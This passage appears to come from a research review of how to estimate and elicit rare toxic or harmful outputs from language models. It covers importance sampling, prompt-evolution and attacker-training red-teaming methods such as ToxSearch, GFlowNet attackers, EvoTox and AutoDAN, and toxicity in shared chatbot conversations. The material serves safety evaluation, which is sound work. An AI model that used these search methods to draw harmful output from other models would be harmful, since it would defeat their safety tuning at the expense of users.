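A bigger problem is that in most experiments the team measured only the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of harmful instructions, or a key word in it. Drawing enough samples to find each request's full probability of harm would have taken too much compute. A model can give the same instructions in many other words, so these figures leave out most of the harm. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team drew 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the key word. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude.

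Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a more efficient way to get the harm probabilities, and Angell and colleagues present their estimates as a way to do this. In principle, the two methods could be combined, with the first step estimating each prompt's harm probability from the unsafe version's samples and the second extending the results to more prompts. However, errors in the first step would affect the second. The line used to extend the results depends on the ten riskiest prompts in the test, which are the most likely to include an estimate that is much too high because of one huge weight.

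### Reweighting prompts instead of outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses importance sampling over prompts rather than responses. It estimates how often a random prompt leads a model to output a particular token. The models use greedy decoding, so the prompt is the only source of randomness.

The researchers tested tiny models with one, two or four layers on eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities of tokens, they ran over four billion prompts of each kind through each model. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 and gave each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model. The best methods sampled more of the prompts that pushed the model towards the chosen token, then reweighted them by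 how likely those prompts were originally. These methods beat those that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and both kinds beat direct sampling.

| Study | What varies | What it estimates | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angell and colleagues | Outputs to one prompt | The prompt's harm probability | Five small safety-tuned models |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts | The highest harm probability among many more prompts | Claude models and two base versions |
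| Wu and Hilton | Prompts, with one fixed output each | The share of prompts that lead to a given token | Three models with up to four layers |

Wu and Hilton note that any red-teaming method could yield a probability in this way, as long as the tester can calculate the weights. That would fill a gap in searches such as ASTPrompter, which finds prompts that draw unsafe text but doesn't measure how often people would send them. But calculating a prompt's weight requires knowing its probability in real use. Wu and Hilton knew this probability exactly because they had designed the random prompts themselves, whereas nobody has a formula for the probability of what people type.

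Parulekar and Liu (2026) followed up this work in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling over prompts often estimates zero probability for the rarest tokens, because the search never finds a prompt that triggers them. They also found that the best method depends on which errors matter more. A method that tends to overestimate did better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a cautious safety test might.

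### What a toxicity estimate would need

To estimate a tuned model's probability of abusive output, a tester could keep the formula and let h(x) be 1 when a toxicity classifier scores the output at 0.5 or more. Removing refusals may not be enough to produce a suitable unsafe version, so the tester would need to make the model ruder, perhaps using the method Angell and colleagues used to make it more flattering. Switching to the deployed model after a few tokens might also work less well, since an insult can come at the end of a long reply.

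Classifier mistakes would be a serious problem because the weights magnify some of them. In the earlier example with one harmful reply, the deployed model refuses 99.99% of the time and the unsafe version 50% of the time, so a refusal has a weight of about 2. If the classifier wrongly flags a single refusal among 500 samples, it adds 2 / 500 = 0.004 to the estimate, which is 40 times the true harm probability. Missing one of the 250 harmful replies lowers the estimate by only 0.4%. Importance sampling reduces the number of samples needed to estimate how often outputs are flagged, but it doesn't make the flags more accurate. Angell and colleagues list fallible judges among the limitations of their work. Perspective tends to overrate the toxicity of harmless text about minorities, and false flags like these could greatly inflate the estimate. A person could catch the worst cases quickly by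 reading the flagged outputs with the largest weights.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) tests toxicity by having a small model write stories, where the rare event is a toxic story. The method doesn't need an unsafe version of the model. The original model starts many stories at once, and at intervals the software copies the partial stories that seem to be heading towards toxicity and drops some of the others. It adjusts the stories' weights so that the total weight of each group of stories stays the same.

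For example, suppose that 2 of 100 partial stories have turned hostile. Each story has a weight of 0.01, so the hostile group has a total weight of 0.02. The software replaces the 100 stories with 50 calm and 50 hostile ones. The 50 hostile stories split the 0.02 equally, so each has a weight of 0.0004. If 5 of the hostile stories end up toxic and no calm ones do, the estimated probability of a toxic story is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002.

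This estimate is unbiased however the software groups the stories, though bad grouping makes it noisier. Liu and colleagues point out that the method also helps when researchers disagree about what counts as toxic. A tester can apply a different definition to the same finished stories and still get an unbiased estimate, whereas an unsafe version built to produce one kind of abuse may rarely produce another.

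### Access, length and realistic prompts

Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights to shift its internal activity and to calculate the probability of each output. A company can use it on its own models, but outside testers can't use it if they can only send prompts to a commercial service.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can estimate the probability of some rare events through an ordinary interface. The team tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long output by moving step by step towards prompts that draw longer replies, tracking how rare those prompts are. With Claude at its higher reasoning setting, about 1 prompt in 3,000 reached the limit of 20,000 tokens, an estimate that took 3,700 queries. But the prompts were artificial strings of tokens generated with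 the help of another model, and changing that model changed the results. The team says the probabilities are useful for comparing models but don't estimate what happens in real use.

The method is also limited by the length of the output. The main experiments of Angell and colleagues cover single replies from small models that don't reason before they answer. For a model that does, the weight includes every token of the reasoning as well as the answer, so small differences can build up over thousands more tokens. In a conversation, the weight is a product over all the model's turns, and the tester also needs a simulated user whose replies resemble a real person's. Angell and colleagues give formulas for both cases but leave the experiments to later work.

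The estimates also describe only how a model responds to 313 harmful requests from a benchmark, and such requests may be rare among the messages it actually receives. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, instead run a new model on simulated everyday use and count its misbehaviour. Their estimates predicted the rates after release better than tests built from deliberately difficult conversations did. Eshra and colleagues note, however, that direct counting loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough. Combining realistic prompts with reweighted outputs would address both problems, and Angell and colleagues call a model of ordinary users an extremely valuable next step.

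## Do findings on unaligned models hold for deployed systems?

Many prompts that elicit toxic text from unaligned models also work on safety-tuned ones, but much less often. The toxicity ranking of unaligned models only weakly predicts the ranking of deployed ones, and their toxicity levels are not useful for predicting the levels in deployed models. The evidence for these claims is thin because most studies of transfer start from a model that already has safety tuning. Real users also seldom send a chatbot the kind of text these tests use.

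### The "challenging" prompts of 2020

Many worst-case tests reuse one old set of prompts, RealToxicityPrompts. It marks about 1,200 of its 100,000 prompts as "challenging" because each drew at least one output scoring 0.9 or more for toxicity from all five base models that Gehman and colleagues tested. Only 327 prompts also drew such an output from every version of GPT-2 that the team had made less toxic. Many of the challenging prompts are toxic themselves. The harmless-looking ones tend to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of".

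*DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the set as its worst case, and *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) used about 1,200 challenging prompts. The prompts still affect tuned models. When GPT-4 generated 25 outputs per prompt, at least one was toxic for 31% of these prompts, compared with 0.3% of non-toxic prompts.

That hundredfold gap is the closest thing to a direct test of whether findings on unaligned models transfer to tuned ones, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing prompts by testing them on base models. The challenging prompts are also far more toxic than the others, with an average score of 0.76. A fairer comparison would use equally toxic prompts that drew only mild text from the base models. Without that comparison, the selection may have done little more than pick out toxic prompts.

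The prompts transfer almost perfectly between base models. Ada and Curie, two smaller versions of GPT-3, were not used to select the prompts, yet both gave toxic output for 100% of them. Hardy and colleagues also found that ASTPrompter's attacks work across base models.

Selecting prompts by their scores makes them look slightly better at eliciting toxic text than they are. To enter the set, a prompt had to draw a toxicity score of at least 0.9 from GPT-3, but when Wang and colleagues ran GPT-3 again, its highest scores averaged 0.84. A prompt that reaches 0.9 once in 25 tries won't always do so again. Chance may not explain the whole drop, since Perspective's scores had fallen in the meantime and the new outputs ran to 150 tokens instead of 20.

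A bigger problem is that the challenging set may leave out most of the prompts that work on tuned models. It contains prompts that drew toxic output from five models from 2020 or earlier, and they weren't selected for their effect on tuned models. If GPT-4's rates held for the whole dataset, about 370 of the challenging prompts would draw toxic output from it, but so would about 230 (0.3%) of the 77,000 non-toxic prompts. (The 0.3% rate is based on about four prompts, so the 230 could be anything from 70 to 660.) The dataset also has about 20,000 other toxic prompts. If only one in 20 of those worked, they would add another 1,000, and a test limited to the challenging set would miss most of the prompts that work on GPT-4.

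### Prompts that worked better on GPT-3 and worse on GPT-4

Wang and colleagues also tried to create harder prompts. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 continue each challenging prompt 25 times, cut the resulting sentences in half, and kept the 1,200 most toxic second halves from each model. The table gives each target model's expected maximum toxicity, measured with a plain system prompt for the two tuned models.

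| Prompts | Average prompt toxicity | GPT-3 (base) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Challenging set | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The new prompts drew more toxic output than the old set from GPT-3, but less from both tuned models. A tester who ranked the three prompt sets by how toxic GPT-3's output was would pick the prompts written by GPT-4 as the worst case, although GPT-4's own output was most toxic on the old set.

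Wang and colleagues suspect that the tuned models refused more of the highly toxic prompts. Their results with the hostile system prompt support this, since GPT-4 scored 0.94 or 0.95 on all three sets in that setting. They nevertheless conclude that more toxic prompts are more likely to produce toxic text. That holds for GPT-3 and for comparisons with non-toxic prompts, but the table contradicts it for tuned models given very toxic prompts under ordinary instructions.

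### Transfer tests that start from tuned models

*ToxSearch* (Shelar and Desell, 2025) describes transfer between models with different safety tuning as underexplored. It tests seven models, all tuned. The method starts with 100 harmful questions and evolves them over 50 rounds. In each round, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rewrites a few questions, for example by swapping a word for its opposite, translating the text into Hindi and back, or merging two questions. A second copy answers each new question once, and Perspective scores the answer. At least one question chosen for rewriting always comes from the highest-scoring group. Ten runs produced 437 different top-scoring questions, and the researchers tried each one once on six other models.

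Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained a small GPT-2 model to write the attacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to settle on the single prompt with the highest reward. The team instead used a method called GFlowNet, which trains the attacker to write each prompt x with a probability proportional to its reward:

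R(x) = exp( (1/β) × average of log t(x, y) ) × π₀(x)^(1/γ)

Here t(x, y) is a classifier's probability that prompt x and reply y are toxic, averaged over five replies. π₀(x) is the probability that the attacker would have written x before this training, so this term rewards natural text, and β and γ set the balance between the two terms. A prompt with twice the reward of another should appear twice as often, instead of replacing it. The team then collected the best prompts and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them.

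| Study | Source of the prompts | Other models | Measure | On the source | On the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shelar and Desell | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Six tuned models | Average toxicity | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Lee and colleagues | Gemma-2b-it | Ten tuned models | Share of prompts that worked | 85% | 23% to 77% |
| Lee and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat | GPT-4o | Share of prompts that worked | 63% | 65% |

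Average toxicity in ToxSearch was 30% to 54% lower on the other models than on the source Llama model, but part of that drop is probably an artefact. The source scores come from the search itself, which kept each prompt because of one high-scoring answer. Some of those answers scored high by chance, so the same prompts would probably score lower on a second run with the same Llama model. The source scores were also low, with an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so only a few of the prompts can have reached the usual threshold of 0.5 even on the source model.

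Shelar and Desell's averages don't support their conclusion that transfer was strongest within the Llama family. The two smaller Llama models averaged 0.158 and 0.193, while the four models from other families averaged between 0.189 and 0.240. The small Llama models also refused or otherwise failed to answer 26% and 44% of the prompts, compared with about 1% or less for the other four. Safety tuning seems to have mattered more than a shared design, so transfer from a model without safety tuning may be weak.

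Lee and colleagues show how much the variety of the prompts matters. An attacker trained with ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time on Gemma-2b-it by writing almost the same prompt again and again, so testing a model with many of its prompts is in effect testing it with one. These prompts worked 91% of the time on Mistral-7B and never on the other nine models.

Lee and colleagues also attacked two models without safety tuning, GPT-2 and Dolly-v2-7b. They trained a separate attacker for each target and tested transfer only from tuned models, so they did not test whether attacks developed against untuned models work on tuned ones. The success rates on the two kinds of target also cannot be compared, because the team used a hate-speech classifier for the untuned models and Llama Guard for the tuned ones. They made this choice because the hate-speech classifier gave high scores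 to hostile requests that the target had refused. In one example, Llama 2 refused a request for ways to poison an invented group, but the request still scored 0.96 on the hate-speech classifier, while Llama Guard gave the exchange 0.02.

The attacks also differed in subject. The published examples for GPT-2 and Dolly mostly bring out racism, sexism and threats, while those for Gemma mostly ask for instructions, such as how to falsify financial records or grow marijuana. So the 85% on Gemma is very weak evidence about abusive language.

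Part of Lee and colleagues' method could be used to test whether findings on unaligned models hold for deployed ones. They kept the prompts from their attack on Gemma-2b-it, scored them again on a new target, and retrained the attacker on the ones that worked. This was more effective than using the old attacker unchanged, and retraining takes about two hours, compared with almost two days for the original search. A tester could search for prompts on an unaligned model, where toxic replies are common enough to learn from, and then rescore them on the tuned one. Lee and colleagues tried reusing prompts this way only between tuned models.

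### An unaligned model as the writer of prompts

Corbo and colleagues avoided the question of transfer by using an uncensored Vicuna to write prompts and measuring toxicity directly on tuned target models. Their method, EvoTox, starts each search with a question from a public set of harmful questions. In each round, Vicuna writes five new versions meant to draw homophobic, insulting, racist, sexist and generally toxic replies. The version that draws the most toxic reply replaces the current question, unless the current question drew a more toxic one.

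The team tested several additions. One gives the writer the toxicity score of the last reply. Another also halves any score above 0.35, to steer the search away from good prompts that have stopped improving. The version with both additions found the highest peak in 54% of cases, against 9% for the basic version, though their typical results were similar. Adding a history of earlier attempts usually worsened results, perhaps because the instructions became too long.

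Each search was repeated 100 times and compared with random questions, two collections of harmful requests, stock jailbreak prompts (templates for getting round refusals) and AutoDAN, an automated jailbreak search. For every combination of writer and target, a random EvoTox run scored higher than a random run of any other method more than 90% of the time. The stock jailbreak prompts sometimes reached higher peaks, however, so EvoTox is better at raising toxicity reliably than at finding the single worst reply. AutoDAN had the lowest refusal rate, but the replies it drew were much less toxic.

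More than 64% of the time, searches in which the uncensored Vicuna wrote the prompts beat searches in which the target wrote its own. The gain could come from using any model other than the target as the writer. But toxicity also rose faster and further with the uncensored Vicuna than with the ordinary one, which has the same number of parameters, so the lack of safety tuning probably explains some of the gain. Larger writers didn't necessarily do better.

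Corbo and colleagues scored the tuned models' own replies, so their results need no correction for safety tuning. For a developer who has both kinds of model, using the unaligned one as they did is safer than testing it in place of the target.

### Does the ranking of models carry over?

Someone choosing between two models needs to know only which is more toxic. The matched pairs that Hawkins and colleagues tested are weak evidence that testing base models can show this. The four base models ranked in almost the same order as their tuned versions, with only the two Gemma models changing places, but with four models, chance alone would produce an order at least this close one time in six.

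Other results give less reason to expect findings on base models to hold after tuning. In the Pythia family of base models, toxicity rose with size up to about 3 billion parameters, but Jain and colleagues found no such pattern in tuned models. As size increased, toxicity fell and then rose in the Llama 2 chat models, but rose and then fell in Tulu 2, another tuned family. All of these differences were small. In the 4chan experiment, the more toxic of two base models was the less toxic one after tuning.

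Even among tuned models, the vulnerability ranking depends on the prompts. With the prompts from their full method, Lee and colleagues found that Gemma-1.1-2b was the most vulnerable of the ten other models, at 77%, and Mistral came fourth, at 67%. With prompts from only the first stage of the same method, Mistral came first, at 44%, and Gemma-1.1-2b fifth, at 12%. These figures cover unsafe output in general, but there is no obvious reason toxicity rankings would be more stable. If two sets of prompts can rank the same models this differently, a test on versions without safety tuning can't be expected to show how the tuned models rank.

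### Who starts the toxicity in real conversations?

Most of the tests so far used half-sentences from the web or requests written to provoke harmful responses. Jain and colleagues compared their web-text prompts with translated messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The multilingual models they tested produced more toxic output in response to the web text. They suggest that preference tuning protects models better against what users type than against toxic text from the web. A simpler explanation is that the web prompts were more toxic, since the team deliberately included many toxic documents.

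In *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024) investigated who causes the toxicity that occurs in conversations with chatbots. They used English conversations from a free website where, in 2023, people tried out various chatbots, most of them small and lightly moderated. They randomly selected 500 conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool scored at least one message 0.25 or higher, then read back from the most toxic message in each to see what had led to it.

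In most cases of toxic output, the user had demanded toxic text or clearly provoked it. The models very rarely became toxic without prompting. Sometimes their responses were more toxic than a user's hint called for. For example, when a user asked for funnier names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway, the model suggested "Sink the Japanese".

The moderation tool also flags sexual and violent content, so many of these conversations involved erotic stories or violent role-play rather than abuse. Schneider and colleagues considered 8% of the tool's labels wrong or debatable. They read only conversations with a high score, so their sample can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot turns toxic in ordinary use.

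The finding seems to conflict with that of Si and colleagues, who found that harmless-looking forum posts led to 62% of one chatbot's toxic replies. But the two studies define a harmless message differently. Si and colleagues used a classifier that scored the words of a single post, while Schneider and colleagues read the conversation and judged what the user wanted. Schneider and colleagues note that users sometimes follow up a request by asking for toxic content in neutral words, such as "Tell me more". A classifier that sees only that message would score it as harmless, but after a violent story it is a request for more violence.

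### Toxicity on five chatbot platforms

In *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 real conversations that chatbot users had shared through public links, mostly between April 2023 and October 2025. They scored the messages with Detoxify, counting scores above 0.1 as toxic, and with OpenAI's moderation tool. The table shows the share of messages each tool flagged.

| Platform | Users (Detoxify) | Chatbot (Detoxify) | Users (OpenAI) | Chatbot (OpenAI) |
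| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 4.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 2.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 5.2% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini | 4.3% | 1.3% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 5.6% | 6.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| All | 4.1% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 3.2% |

Detoxify rates users as more toxic than chatbots on every platform except Claude, while OpenAI's tool rates chatbots as at least slightly more toxic than users on every platform except Gemini. The tools also rank the platforms differently. Claude has the most toxic replies by Detoxify's scores but is just below the overall rate by OpenAI's. Claude's figures come from only 946 conversations, so a few long ones could have a large effect.

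The threshold of 0.1 is far below the usual 0.5, so many of the messages that Detoxify flagged are probably mild. The platforms also attract different users, so ranking them by toxicity doesn't show which models are more toxic. On Perplexity, for example, 63% of requests were for information, and such requests are unlikely to prompt rude replies.

Yan and colleagues then tested whether toxic users get toxic replies. For each conversation, they averaged the scores of the user's messages and of the chatbot's replies. They compared the two averages using rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, and ordinary correlation, which also considers their size.

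| Platform | Rank (Detoxify) | Ordinary (Detoxify) | Rank (OpenAI) | Ordinary (OpenAI) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Grok | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Gemini | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Claude | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.80 |

The link between prompt and output toxicity, which is strong in base models, also exists in deployed systems, but its strength there is hard to judge. Most conversations have scores close to zero, so the rank correlation mainly reflects differences between harmless conversations, such as whether they mention a sensitive subject. The ordinary correlation gives more weight to the few conversations with high scores, and for ChatGPT it ranges from 0.30 to 0.53 depending on the tool. Neither correlation is comparable with the 0.65 that Jain and colleagues found for base models, because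 that figure came from single outputs and a set of prompts with a lot of added toxicity.

The correlations don't show what causes what. A chatbot may follow a user's tone, but the user may also be responding to the chatbot, and both will use similar words if they discuss the same subject. In the conversations Schneider and colleagues read, some users swore at a chatbot because it had refused a request or given a poor answer. People also choose which conversations to share, and may leave out embarrassing ones or favour shocking ones.

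### Filters, system prompts and long conversations

The replies in ShareChat came from finished products, with whatever safeguards each company used. Most laboratory tests omit these safeguards. Jain and colleagues, for example, tested models without the classifiers that companies may add to check inputs and outputs, and switched off the safety settings for GPT-3.5.

Filters could make a deployed system much less toxic than its underlying model. Suppose an input filter stops half of the prompts that would have led to toxic output, and an output filter catches 90% of the toxic outputs that remain. Users would then see only a twentieth of the toxicity measured by testing the model alone. This estimate holds only if the prompts resemble those used to measure the filters. A search run against the whole system will favour prompts that get past both filters.

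Filters can also distort the measurement. If a company blocks every output that scores 0.5 or more on some classifier, a tester who uses the same classifier will find no toxicity, even though abuse in polite language would still reach users. To test such a system, the tester needs a different classifier or human raters.

System prompts can raise or lower measured toxicity. A hostile one raised GPT-4's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 0.3% to 100%. Companies that build on a model write their own system prompts, so a test that uses only a "helpful assistant" prompt covers just one of many products.

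Conversation length also matters. Most of the tests collect single replies, whereas conversations in ShareChat contain 4.6 replies on average, and a few contain hundreds. If every reply had the overall 1.6% chance of a Detoxify flag, a conversation of average length would have about a 7% chance of containing at least one flagged reply. Only 3.0% of conversations contained one. This is partly because most conversations are shorter than average, but flagged replies probably also cluster in a small number of conversations, which a test of separate prompts can't reproduce.

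Test prompts can also be more toxic than what users typically write. About 22% of RealToxicityPrompts scored as toxic, while Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user messages in ShareChat, even at a much lower threshold. A developer who wants to know the toxicity rate in everyday use can test the product on realistic messages, as Williams and colleagues did in their simulations. This requires no unaligned model, but it will rarely elicit the worst cases.

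### What developers could test

Outside researchers usually can't compare a company's unaligned model with its product, because companies rarely release both. The companies do have unaligned versions, such as the helpful-only models that Anthropic and OpenAI used to test for other harms.

A direct test would run the same prompts on the unaligned version, the tuned model and the finished product. It would sample many outputs per prompt and score them all with the same classifier, preferably one that the product's filters don't use. The developer could then check whether the prompts with the highest rates of toxic output on the unaligned version also have the highest rates on the product. The prompts would need to include harmless-looking ones and real user messages, since a set chosen for its effect on the unaligned version would miss prompts that produce toxic output only on the product.
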